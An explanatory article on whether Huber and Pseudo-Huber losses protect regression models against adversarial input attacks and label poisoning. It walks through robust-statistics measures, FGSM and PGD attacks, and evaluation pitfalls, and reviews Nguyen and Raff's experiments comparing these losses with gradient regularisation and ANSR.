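# Huber and Pseudo-Huber losses as defences against adversarial attacks on regression models

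## Regression losses, outliers and the kinds of attack

The Huber and Pseudo-Huber losses are formulas for scoring the errors of a regression model, which predicts a number such as a house price or the output of a wind farm. Statisticians use them to keep a few wildly wrong data points from distorting a fit. Machine-learning researchers have asked whether they also protect a model against someone who deliberately tampers with its data. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, trained small neural networks with the Pseudo-Huber loss and then attacked their inputs. They knew of no earlier direct test of whether a simple change of loss makes such attacks less successful. Whether these losses protect a model depends a good deal on what the attacker can change, and when.

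### Squared error and one bad reading

A regression model f takes an input x, usually a list of numbers called features, and returns a prediction f(x). Each training point pairs an input with its true value y, the label. The residual is the true value minus the prediction, r = y − f(x). Training adjusts the model's parameters until the total loss over all training points is as small as possible, and the usual loss is the squared error, r²/2. (The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of r² without the half.)

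Suppose a wind farm produced 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 megawatts in five hours with the same forecast wind speed. The five inputs are identical, so the model must give one prediction for all of them, and the squared error is smallest when it predicts the mean output, 10. If a logging fault turns one of the 10s into 110, the mean rises to 30, far above anything the farm produced.

At a prediction of 10, the bad reading contributes 100²/2 = 5,000 to the loss, and the other four together contribute 1. Raising the prediction to 30 increases the contribution of the four good readings to 801 but reduces that of the bad one to 3,200, so the total loss falls by 1,000. Squaring the errors therefore favours a prediction that is badly wrong about four readings because it is somewhat closer to the fifth.

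The derivative of the loss, written ψ, measures how strongly a training point with a given residual pulls on the fit. At the best prediction in this example, the pulls cancel out. For squared error, ψ(r) = r, so the bad reading pulls upward with force 80, and it takes all four good readings, pulling downward with 21, 20, 20 and 19, to balance it.

### The Huber and Pseudo-Huber losses

One remedy is to minimise the absolute error |r|, whose derivative has magnitude 1 for any nonzero residual. The best single prediction is then the median, which stays at 10 in the example. But the absolute error has a corner at zero, where its derivative jumps from −1 to 1, and small residuals influence the fit as much as large ones.

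The Huber loss joins the two. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, describe it as a loss that interpolates between quadratic and linear penalties. With a steepness parameter δ > 0, it is

- r²/2 when |r| ≤ δ
- δ|r| − δ²/2 when |r| > δ

The subtracted term makes the two pieces meet at δ with the same slope. The derivative ψ(r) is r when |r| ≤ δ. For larger residuals it is δ or −δ, with the same sign as r.

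The Pseudo-Huber loss is a smooth version:

δ²(√(1 + (r/δ)²) − 1), with derivative ψ(r) = r/√(1 + (r/δ)²).

For small residuals, the Pseudo-Huber loss is close to r²/2, and for large ones it approaches a straight line of slope δ, so the pull of a point approaches δ without reaching it. In practice, the Pseudo-Huber loss differs from the Huber loss mainly for mid-sized residuals. At r = δ, its pull is 71% of the Huber pull. Its curvature also changes gradually, while that of the Huber loss drops from 1 to 0 at δ.

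With δ = 1, the pulls at four residuals are as follows.

| Residual | Squared error | Absolute error | Huber | Pseudo-Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A point with residual 50 pulls a hundred times as hard as a point with residual 0.5 under squared error, but only twice as hard under the Huber loss with δ = 1. In the wind-farm example, the Huber loss with this δ gives a prediction of 10.33 and the Pseudo-Huber loss gives 10.38, compared with 30 for squared error. Changing the bad reading from 110 to 11,000 would not change the Huber prediction. However, the bad reading still has a pull of δ, and the pulls of several bad readings on the same side add up. The parameter δ is in the units of the label (here megawatts), and choosing it involves a trade-off between protection and accuracy on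 clean data.

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the loss in 1964 for data in which most observations follow a normal distribution and a small fraction carry gross errors. It gives the estimator with the lowest large-sample variance under the worst symmetric pattern of errors. Even in that worst case, the errors do not respond to the data. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) contrasts Huber's model, in which observations come from a mixture of a clean distribution and an unknown contaminating one, with an adversary who may look at the clean sample before choosing which points to replace. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) describes a strong version of this adversary, who also knows the true model and the algorithm.

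The difference appears even with five readings. The logging fault happened to overwrite one of the 10s. An attacker who could see the readings would overwrite the 9 instead, which would move the Huber prediction to 10.5, because it removes a downward pull on the prediction as well as adding an upward one.

### Influence function and breakdown point

Robust statistics has two standard measures of how far bad data can move an estimate. The influence function, which goes back to work by Frank Hampel, concerns a very small amount of contamination. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Mix a tiny share t of copies of one point z into the data, see how far the estimate moves, divide by t, and let t shrink to zero:

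IF(z) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tP_z) − T(F)] / t

Here F is the distribution of the data, T(F) is the estimate computed from it, and P_z is a distribution with all its weight on z. If the estimate is the mean μ, the contaminated mean is (1 − t)μ + tz. The influence of z is therefore z − μ, and its size grows without limit as z moves away from μ.

Marusic and colleagues recall that, for estimates that minimise a total loss, the influence function is proportional to the derivative of that loss. For an estimate of a single centre, the influence of a point under the Huber loss is ψ(r) divided by the share of data with residuals smaller than δ. If the data are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and δ = 1, about 68% of residuals fall in that range, so a point's influence never exceeds about 1.46, however distant the point is.

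The breakdown point, which concerns large amounts of contamination, is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A single corrupted point can do this to the mean. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that any symmetric loss whose ψ is bounded and never decreases has a breakdown point of 1/2 when it estimates a centre. This covers both the Huber and the Pseudo-Huber loss. A higher breakdown point is hardly possible, because once half the data are corrupted, there is no way to tell which half is sound.

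That 1/2 does not hold for regression in general. Marusic and colleagues note that a bounded ψ is generally not enough to guarantee it when there are several parameters to estimate. In linear regression, for example, a training point's pull on the model's weights is ψ(r) multiplied by its input x. The Huber loss caps ψ(r) but not x, so a leverage point, whose input lies far from all the others, can still pull very hard.

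The breakdown point is also a crude measure, because an adversary can make an estimate badly wrong with far fewer changes than it takes to make the error unbounded. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, instead ask how many observations an adversary must change to move an estimate by a fixed amount, and how far m changed observations can move it. Their formula for the largest possible shift, applied to the original five wind-farm readings with the Huber loss at δ = 1, gives 0.5 megawatts for one changed reading, 1 megawatt for two and no limit for three.

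### Four adversaries

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) separates attacks on a finished model (evasion) from attacks on its training (poisoning). It also treats control over training labels as a separate capability. For the Huber and Pseudo-Huber losses, it helps to distinguish four adversaries.

An attacker **who changes inputs at prediction time** targets a finished model that was trained on clean data. The attacker slightly alters the input of a new case, such as the wind speeds in a weather forecast, to move the prediction. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) points out that wind-power models often take such data from public sources that hackers could corrupt. The attack radius ε limits how far the attacker may move the input.

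An attacker who **corrupts training labels** falsifies some of the recorded outputs but cannot change the inputs. In training, a false label resembles the logging fault above, except that the attacker chooses which points to falsify and by how much.

An attacker who also chooses training inputs can insert or rewrite whole training points, and so can create leverage points. For example, a falsified record might combine a wind speed far from that in any other record with whatever output the attacker wants.

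Classical robust statistics assumes that at least half of the data are uncorrupted. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, Lai and Bayraktar (2018) drop this assumption and consider an attacker who has access to the whole training set and can change every point slightly. They cap the average size of the changes, because an attacker with no limit could make any estimate meaningless. They measure the damage with an adversarial influence function, which is the rate at which the estimate moves as the cap rises from zero.

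The Huber loss was designed for something close to the second of these situations, except that the outliers occur by chance rather than through an attack. In an input attack, the training data may contain no outliers.

### Two standard input attacks

Researchers usually test a model against input attacks by assuming that the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. Nguyen and Raff make this assumption and use the two attack methods found in most of the literature.

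*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the input in a single step. The attacker runs the model on x, computes the loss J between the prediction and the true value, and then computes the gradient of J with respect to the input, holding the weights fixed. The gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature grows. The attacker uses only the signs of these rates, moving each feature by the full radius ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

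x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

No single feature changes by more than ε, but the effects add up across features. For a linear model with n weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the output moves by ε·m·n. With 100 features, an average weight size of 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, the prediction shifts by 5. This does not require a deep network, and *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) applies FGSM to an ordinary least-squares model that predicts signal loss in 5G wireless networks.

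By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is −ψ(r) times the gradient of the prediction, and ψ(r) has the same sign as r. FGSM therefore lowers a prediction that is already too low and raises one that is already too high. Because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, it takes the same step with squared, absolute, Huber or Pseudo-Huber loss, as long as the residual is not zero.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps. After each one the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new input, and moves any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range:

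xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ)))

where α is the step size and J(xᵗ) is the loss at the current input. Nguyen and Raff take ten steps of 0.025 within a radius of 0.1. Four steps in a constant direction are enough to reach the edge, so the remaining six serve to correct features whose best direction has changed along the way. On a linear model, where the direction never changes, PGD ends up where FGSM does.

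PGD searches for the worst input but can miss it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, so for regression it is safer to treat the error under PGD as a lower bound on the worst error an attack could cause.

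In regression, a random start also helps when the attacker does not know the true value. This is often the case, and *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests assuming that the model's own prediction is close to the true value. If the attacker substitutes that prediction, the residual is zero, so the gradient of the squared error is zero and the first step leaves the input unchanged unless the search starts from a slightly different input.

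### Why damage is a matter of degree

An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it changes the predicted class, so even a large change in the classifier's internal scores may do no harm. A regression model has no such margin, and almost any change to the input changes the output somewhat. This sensitivity can be necessary, since a forecast that ignored changes in wind speed would be useless. Nguyen and Raff observe that the methods for proving a classifier safe rely on its prediction staying the same under small perturbations, and they see no obvious way to adapt these methods to regression.

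Researchers who want a yes-or-no measure of success therefore have to choose a threshold. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), on models that read brain signals, counts an attack as successful when the output exceeds the true value by at least a preset amount. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires a minimum deviation from the model's original output. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a defence could look strong at one threshold and weak at another.

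Attackers' aims also vary. According to *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (2021), most attacks on regression models have been untargeted, meaning that they make the error as large as possible. Heinrich and colleagues add semi-targeted attacks, which keep the false prediction within bounds the attacker sets, and targeted attacks, which steer it towards a chosen value. They note that an untargeted attack may produce a forecast so implausible that the operator spots it. An attacker hoping to profit on the energy market would probably prefer a forecast that is wrong by a believable amount.

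Two continuous measures avoid the threshold. The prediction shift, |f(x + Δ) − f(x)|, is how far the output moves when the attacker adds a change Δ to the input. The attacked error is the error against the true value after the attack, usually measured as MSE, and the clean error is the same measure on unaltered inputs. An attack can shift the prediction and still reduce the error. For example, if the true output is 12 megawatts and an attack moves the prediction from 10 to 13, the shift is 3 but the absolute error falls from 2 to 1. Even when an attack always pushes the prediction away from the true value, the attacked error depends on both the clean error and the shift, because a clean residual of size |r| and a shift of s give a squared error of (|r| + s)². A model can therefore have a lower attacked error than another because it was more accurate before the attack, even though its predictions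 move just as far.

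## What the training loss can change when inputs are attacked

A trained regression model is a formula with fixed weights, such as f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, and the training loss is not part of it. If training with squared error and training with the Huber loss produced the same weights, any change to an input would shift both models' predictions by the same amount. The choice of loss can therefore affect how far an attack shifts a prediction only by changing the weights.

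During training, the Huber loss limits how much a false label can affect each weight update. This limit has no effect at prediction time, because the weights are no longer being updated.

### The same attack under every common loss

An attacker usually needs a loss to maximise as a measure of damage, and could pick the one the defender trained with. Squared, absolute, Huber and Pseudo-Huber loss all give the same strongest possible attack, just as they give the same FGSM and PGD steps. All four rise with the size of the residual, so they rank the inputs within the attacker's reach in the same order and share the same worst input. This holds for any model with a single numeric output, including a neural network.

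Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, derive the best attack explicitly for a linear model f(x) = wᵀx, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. If the attacker may move each feature by at most ε, the best change under squared error is

Δ = −ε · sign(r) · sign(w)

For a linear model with weights w, the change Δ that most increases the squared loss is the FGSM step when each input can change by at most ε. If the limit applies instead to the Euclidean length of Δ, the best Δ has length ε and points along w or directly against it. The linear part of the Huber loss, δ|r| − δ²/2, is largest exactly where the squared residual r² is largest, so both solutions are the same as for squared loss and neither contains the steepness parameter δ.

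The attacker can also work without a loss function, using only the gradient of the model. The largest error within the attack radius always occurs at either the highest or the lowest prediction the attacker can produce there. The attacker can therefore push the prediction as high as possible, then as low as possible, and keep whichever result is further from the true value. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) similarly defines an adversarial example for regression as the point within the attack radius where the output deviates most.

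### Exceptions and hidden gradients

The loss can still affect a gradient-based attack in a few cases. One is the zero residual mentioned earlier, which an attacker can get around by starting from a random point or by following the gradient of the model's output instead of the loss.

When a model has several outputs, squared error and the Huber loss can give different attack directions. Suppose a model forecasts the output of two wind farms, and its forecasts are too high by 10 and 1 megawatts. Raising one feature by one unit raises the first forecast by 1 and lowers the second by 2. Under squared error, the total loss changes at a rate of 10 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 8, so the attacker raises the feature. If the defender applies the Huber loss with δ = 1 to each output separately, its derivatives with respect to the two forecasts are both 1, and the rate is 1 − 2 = −1. An attacker who followed the Huber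 gradient would lower the feature, which would at first reduce the total squared error. The two directions match if the loss depends only on the length of the vector of residuals.

The size of the gradient can also matter, because some attacks take steps proportional to the gradient instead of using only its direction. At a residual of 5, the Huber gradient with δ = 1 is a fifth of the squared-error gradient, so the first step is a fifth as long. An evaluation with a small, fixed number of such steps could make the Huber model look safer only because the attack changed the input less.

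A bounded loss causes a more serious problem. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) includes the truncated loss among common regression losses. This loss equals r²/2 up to a threshold and is constant beyond it, so its derivative past the threshold is zero. An attack that follows the gradient of this loss stops moving there, however sensitive the model is. The Huber and Pseudo-Huber losses avoid this problem because they cap the derivative at δ but keep rising as the residual grows.

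Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because it computes a misleading gradient. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a case in classifiers trained on voting data. After training, some of the models were so confident in their answers that the gradient was exactly zero in the computer's limited-precision arithmetic. The attacks failed and the models looked robust until the researchers attacked them with a modified loss, which showed that gradient masking had not made them secure.

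*Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies several checks that can expose the problem to its own defence, which protects a type of image classifier. PGD should do more damage than FGSM, an attacker who knows the model's weights should do more damage than one who does not, and damage should keep growing with the attack radius. If random sampling finds harmful inputs that gradient attacks miss, something is wrong with the gradients. *DRIFT* (2025) tests the gradients directly by measuring their length and by comparing the slope they predict in ten random directions with the slope observed after a small step. A truncated loss would pass the slope comparison because it is flat beyond its threshold, but its gradient length of zero would reveal the problem. For a regression model, it seems simplest to run both tests on the prediction instead of the loss.

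### How far a linear prediction moves

For a linear model, the prediction shift has an exact formula. Changing the input by Δ changes the prediction by wᵀΔ, whatever the original input was. The largest possible shift is therefore

max |wᵀΔ| = ε‖w‖\*

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, meaning the largest value of wᵀu over all changes u of size at most 1. Which norm this is depends on how one measures the size of a change. Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the two usual cases. If the limit ε applies to each feature separately, ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. If it applies to the straight-line length of the change, ‖w‖\* is the ordinary length of w.

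If a linear model has weights w = (2, −1) and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, the attacker can raise the prediction by at most 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, by adding 0.1 to the first feature and subtracting 0.1 from the second. Reversing both signs lowers the prediction by the same amount. If the limit of 0.1 applies instead to the straight-line length of the change, the largest shift is 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22. With the weights fixed, neither maximum depends on the loss, the label or δ.

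The loss comes in only when one converts the shift into a penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex and never decreases as the residual grows in size, its worst value under attack is the loss at a residual of |r| + ε‖w‖\*. The attack adds the same amount to the residual in every case, and the loss then determines how heavily that addition counts. (The same formula can serve as a training objective, which does change the weights.)

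The result for linear models also holds approximately for neural networks when the attack is small. Near a given input, the network behaves like a linear model whose weights are its gradient at that input, so the prediction can shift by roughly ε times the dual norm of the gradient. With a larger attack radius, the gradient may change between the original and attacked inputs, and the approximation can fail.

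### Why the robust loss is a poor measure of damage

Suppose the model with weights (2, −1) has a residual of 5 on some input, and the attack raises it to 5.3. The losses change as follows.

| Measure | Before | After | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the residual | 5 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Squared error, r²/2 | 12.5 | 14.045 | 1.545 | 12.4% |
| Huber loss, δ = 1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 6.7% |

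These rows describe the same model, input and attack. If a researcher measured the damage to a squared-error model in squared error and the damage to a Huber model in Huber loss, the attack would appear to do about a fifth as much damage to the Huber model, even if the two models had identical weights. Reducing δ would make the Huber model look even more robust. With δ = 0.1, the same attack raises the Huber loss by only 0.03.

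This problem also affects guarantees. Chu bounds the rise in loss under attack by bounding how far the network's output can move and multiplying by the loss's maximum slope. For the Huber loss, the result is δ times the bound on the output. For squared error, no finite bound holds for all residuals, because the same shift in output raises the loss more as the residual grows. The Huber bound is mathematically correct, but halving δ halves it without making the predictions any more stable.

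The remedy is to score every model with the same measure. Nguyen and Raff have their attacker maximise squared error whichever loss the network was trained with, and they report MSE throughout. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) also trains some of its models with a Huber loss (δ = 0.2), but scores all of them in squared error, with and without an attack. Other measures can also be reasonable. If a wind-farm operator pays a fixed penalty for each megawatt of forecast error, absolute error would describe the harm better, but the comparison would need to use it for all models.

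### How outliers change the slope

The training loss can matter when the training data contain outliers, because the two losses then lead to different weights. If a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, is fitted to the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1), which include no outliers, both losses give the correct slope of 1. An attacker who can move x by 0.1 can then shift the prediction by 0.1 under either loss.

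With a false training point added at (1, 11), the best slope under squared error is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the x², which is (1 + 1 + 11)/3 = 4.33. Under the Huber loss with δ = 1, the false point contributes a gradient of magnitude 1. The two clean points each contribute w − 1 in the opposite direction, so the slope w settles where 2(w − 1) = 1, at 1.5. The Huber loss reduces the prediction shift by almost two-thirds, from 0.43 to 0.15.

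If the false point is at (1, −2) instead, the squared-error slope is (1 + 1 − 2)/3 = 0. The model predicts zero for every input, and no attack can move it. The Huber slope is 0.5, so the Huber model has the larger prediction shift. (The Pseudo-Huber loss behaves similarly in both cases, with slopes of 1.57 and 0.48.)

The table's last column shows the squared residual, r², at the clean point (1, 1), before and after an attack of radius 0.1.

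| False point | Loss | Slope | Prediction shift | r² at (1, 1), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 1 | 0.10 | 0 → 0.01 |
| (1, 11) | Squared error | 4.33 | 0.43 | 11.11 → 14.19 |
| (1, 11) | Huber | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.42 |
| (1, −2) | Squared error | 0 | 0 | 1 → 1 |
| (1, −2) | Huber | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.30 |

The Huber model has the lower error under attack in both cases. With the false point at (1, −2), its prediction moves further than the other model's, and its error is lower only because it was more accurate before the attack. With the false point at (1, 11), most of the difference in error was also there before the attack.

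In this example, if the false point is at (1, b), the Huber loss increases the shift only when b lies between −3.5 and −0.5, where its line is steeper than the squared-error line. The squared-error slope is (2 + b)/3, which can be arbitrarily large in either direction, while the Huber slope stays between 0.5 and 1.5. At b = −20, for instance, the squared-error slope is −6 and the Huber slope is 0.5. A false label at x = 0 does not affect the slope, because its pull is ψ(r) multiplied by an input of zero.

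The effect of many outliers depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the errors average out to zero at every input, the weights of a linear model trained with squared error scatter around the true weights from one sample to the next. This scatter generally makes the average norm of the weights larger than the norm of the true weights, and never smaller. Since the Huber loss reduces the scatter when large errors are common, it should usually reduce the prediction shift. Systematic errors can instead shrink the weights. For example, a faulty meter that often records zero output on the windiest days flattens the fitted line, and a loss less affected by those readings would correctly make the forecast more sensitive to wind speed.

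Changing the loss has little effect when there are no outliers. If no residual of the squared-error fit exceeds δ, a linear model has the same best fit under the Huber loss. The best fit under the Pseudo-Huber loss can differ a little, because that loss has a slightly smaller gradient than squared error at every nonzero residual.

### Does avoiding outliers lead to simpler functions?

Nguyen and Raff give a more general reason to expect protection. Robust losses give better fits when the training data contain outliers, and they argue that by avoiding the influence of outliers, models also avoid learning "more complex functions (with more room for adversaries to operate)". In their experiments, the Pseudo-Huber loss reduced the error under attack on four of six tasks. This is consistent with their argument but could have other causes.

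The Lipschitz constant is one way to measure how "complex" a model is. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as the maximum change in a function's value per unit of change in its input. For a linear model, it is the dual norm of the weights. If a model has Lipschitz constant K, an attack of radius ε can shift its prediction by at most Kε. A smaller constant is not always better, since the useless flat line in the example above has a constant of zero. The constant also describes only the steepest part of the function. Nguyen and Raff point out that a single global limit gives little information about the safety of flatter regions, and that a good model may need to be steeper in some places than in others.

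Outliers can force a flexible model to be steep. If two training inputs are 0.1 apart, and one has a label of 10 and the other a false label of 110, any function that passes through both points has a Lipschitz constant of at least 100/0.1 = 1,000. A robust loss does not necessarily prevent this. A network that is large enough and trained for long enough can reproduce every training label, including the false ones, and its loss is then zero under squared error, Huber and Pseudo-Huber alike. Huber and Pseudo-Huber limit an outlier's influence, which makes a difference when the network cannot fit all the points or when training stops before it does.

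Most of the evidence that false labels make models vulnerable comes from classifiers that fit all their training data. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that when the training error is zero, the error under attack rises with the share of false labels. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proved that, given enough data, fitting uniformly random false labels guarantees some vulnerability. In its experiments, natural labelling mistakes did less harm than random ones. For models trained on attacked inputs, *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that rises as the training examples get harder and as the squared error on them falls. Its numerical estimates of the constant also grew much faster during training on hard examples than on easy ones.

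There is also evidence that false labels do not always make the learned function steeper. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) replaced a growing share of a classifier's training labels with random ones and found that its Lipschitz constant fell steadily. Random labels pull in no consistent direction, so they weaken the pattern the network can learn, much as the false point at (1, −2) flattened the line. The findings probably differ because some networks fitted the false labels more closely than others. A network that fits each false label has to bend sharply between neighbouring points, while one that averages over them becomes flatter. A loss that ignored the false labels would make only the first kind of network less steep.

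A network trained with a robust loss can still become more sensitive to its input. Chu trained a small network, with absolute error as the loss, to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from map coordinates. As the training loss fell, all three of Chu's measures of sensitivity to the input rose, including one based on the Lipschitz constant. The network had to respond to location to predict travel times well.

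Unlike a Huber loss, a limit on the Lipschitz constant directly restricts how much a network's output can change when its input changes. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) fitted networks to points on a sine curve, one of which had far more noise than the rest. An unconstrained network bent towards the noisy point. A network with a maximum slope of 1, the same as the sine curve's, was almost unaffected by it, because no function within that limit could reach the point and still fit its neighbours. Limiting the slope can therefore protect against outliers, but this doesn't imply that a loss that resists outliers also limits the slope.

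*Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) measured robustness to corrupted labels and sensitivity to input changes in models trained with squared error, absolute error and a histogram loss. The histogram loss trains a model to predict probabilities for a series of output ranges. Absolute error, whose gradient with respect to the prediction is bounded like that of the Huber loss, protected best against corrupted labels, and squared error protected worst. But the models trained with the histogram loss had the smallest gradients with respect to their inputs.

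## The direct test on neural networks

In an experiment published in December 2018, Nguyen and Raff used the Pseudo-Huber loss as a comparison for their own defence, a training penalty called adversarial numerical stability regularisation (ANSR). ANSR discourages a network from giving very different predictions for neighbouring inputs. They wanted to rule out the possibility that it was only an indirect imitation of a robust loss. They reasoned that if it was, a real robust loss should do better, and the two defences should succeed on the same tasks. So they also trained networks that differed from ordinary ones only in using the Pseudo-Huber loss.

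Their claim to have run the first direct test of a loss change needs a small qualification, because *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compared image classifiers trained with MSE and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, in the same month. The upper bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants were smaller for the MSE networks on every dataset, by up to a factor of three. So the choice of loss can alter a network's sensitivity, though squared error was the safer choice in that comparison.

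### Six prediction tasks

Nguyen and Raff used five datasets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. The condition-based maintenance (CBM) dataset, from a simulated naval vessel, has two values to predict, so there were six tasks.

| Task | Value to predict | Data points | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Median house value, in thousands of dollars | 506 | 13 |
| Crime | Murders in a community in 1995 | 2,215 | 101 |
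| CT Slices | Position of a CT image along the body | 53,500 | 384 |
| Malware | Risk score of a program, from 0 to 1 | 107,856 | 482 |
| CBM Compressor | Decay of a gas turbine's compressor | 11,934 | 16 |
| CBM Turbine | Decay of the turbine itself | 11,934 | 16 |

Each network had a single hidden layer with as many units as there were features. Nguyen and Raff normalised the features but not the labels, so the errors are in each label's squared units and cannot be compared across tasks. The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.1 in normalised units, using either FGSM or ten steps of PGD. As in most such tests, the assumption is that changes this small do not alter the true value.

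To set the strength of each defence, they tried random values and kept those that gave the lowest error under PGD. For the Pseudo-Huber loss, they drew δ uniformly between 0.01 and 16. They then trained each network six times from different random starting weights and reported the mean and standard deviation of the test error.

### Two defences that penalise sensitivity

The Pseudo-Huber networks had two rivals, both of which act on sensitivity directly. One was gradient regularisation, which several groups had already proposed for classifiers. When each feature can move by at most ε, a small attack can raise the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the components of ∇ₓℓ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Gradient regularisation adds this sum to the training loss:

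ℓ(r) + σ‖∇ₓℓ(r)‖₁

In theory, σ should equal the attack radius, which is 0.1 here. Nguyen and Raff searched values of σ up to 16 to make the competing method as strong as possible.

Some evidence for this approach comes from image classifiers. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that gradient size was a stable indicator, throughout training, of how much an attack raised the loss. In *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks* (2021), a gradient penalty made a classifier significantly more robust and increased training time by 14%.

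In regression, the penalty vanishes at any training point that the network fits exactly, however steep the network is there, because the gradient of the loss is proportional to the pull ψ(r). *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) avoids this problem by penalising the squared slopes of the network's output instead.

ANSR compares predictions at nearby inputs. For each training point (x, y), it finds the nearest other training input, whose label is y′. It then draws random changes Δ, no larger than β times the distance to that neighbour, and computes d = f(x) − f(x + Δ), the resulting change in the prediction. The penalty is

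Ω = average of ℓ(d), counting d as zero whenever |d| ≤ |y − y′|

and the network minimises ℓ(r) + λΩ, with Ω averaged over the training points.

For example, suppose one hour in a wind farm's records has a wind speed of 8 metres per second and an output of 10 megawatts, and the most similar hour has 8.2 metres per second and 11 megawatts. With β = 1, ANSR tries wind speeds within 0.2 of 8. Predictions that differ by up to 1 megawatt from the one at 8 incur no penalty, because the data vary that much over that distance. A difference of 3 megawatts incurs a penalty of 3² = 9, since Nguyen and Raff define squared error without the half. They average this penalty over 100 random changes.

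The allowance is meant to keep the penalty from flattening a function that really varies, and gradient regularisation has none. But ANSR relies on both labels being roughly right, because a false label on the neighbouring point would widen the allowance and let the network be steep where it shouldn't be.

### Results

FGSM and PGD gave almost the same errors on most tasks, so the table shows only PGD. All figures are MSE on the test set.

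| Task | Clean: no defence | Clean: Pseudo-Huber | Clean: ANSR | PGD: no defence | PGD: Pseudo-Huber | PGD: ANSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 14.7 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 43.6 | 25.0 |
| Crime | 1,840 | 295 | 252 | 2,010 | 354 | 287 |
| CT Slices | 94.1 | 96.4 | 145 | 522 | 545 | 321 |
| Malware | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.322 | 0.287 | 0.251 |
| CBM Compressor | 0.00034 | 0.00035 | 0.00031 | 0.0173 | 0.0144 | 0.0118 |
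| CBM Turbine | 0.00014 | 0.00013 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0154 | 0.0127 |

The Pseudo-Huber loss reduced the attacked error on four tasks and increased it on CT Slices and CBM Turbine. ANSR had a lower attacked error than Pseudo-Huber on all six tasks. On CT Slices, however, ANSR's clean error was about 50% higher than the undefended network's.

Gradient regularisation also had a lower attacked error than Pseudo-Huber on every task except Crime, though on CBM Compressor the two were almost level (0.0142 and 0.0144). On Boston, it reduced the attacked error to 37.3. On Crime, it barely helped, with an attacked error of 1,910. Its best result was on Malware, where the attacked error fell to 0.157 with σ = 2.9, 29 times the theoretical value. The 0.157 is probably a little too low, because FGSM raised the error of the same networks to 0.169, so PGD must have missed some harmful inputs.

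The Malware results also show that some of these improvements are modest. The risk score lies between 0 and 1, so a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an MSE of at most 0.25, with or without an attack. Under PGD, the undefended and Pseudo-Huber networks both did worse than that, and ANSR did no better.

### Better accuracy or less sensitivity?

A network's error under attack is its clean error, measured before the attack, plus the rise that the attack causes. On Crime, the Pseudo-Huber loss reduced the error under attack by 1,656, and 1,545 of that, about 93%, came from lower clean error. The rest came from a smaller rise during the attack, 59 instead of 170.

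The table shows the same calculation for every task. Each change is the Pseudo-Huber figure minus the undefended one, so a negative number is an improvement. The last column gives the standard deviations of the error under attack across the six retrainings, first without a defence and then with Pseudo-Huber.

| Task | Change in attacked error | From clean error | From the rise under attack | Standard deviations |
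|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −5.3 | −0.3 | −5.0 | 2.0, 1.8 |
| Crime | −1,656 | −1,545 | −111 | 181, 38 |
| CT Slices | +23 | +2 | +21 | 25, 68 |
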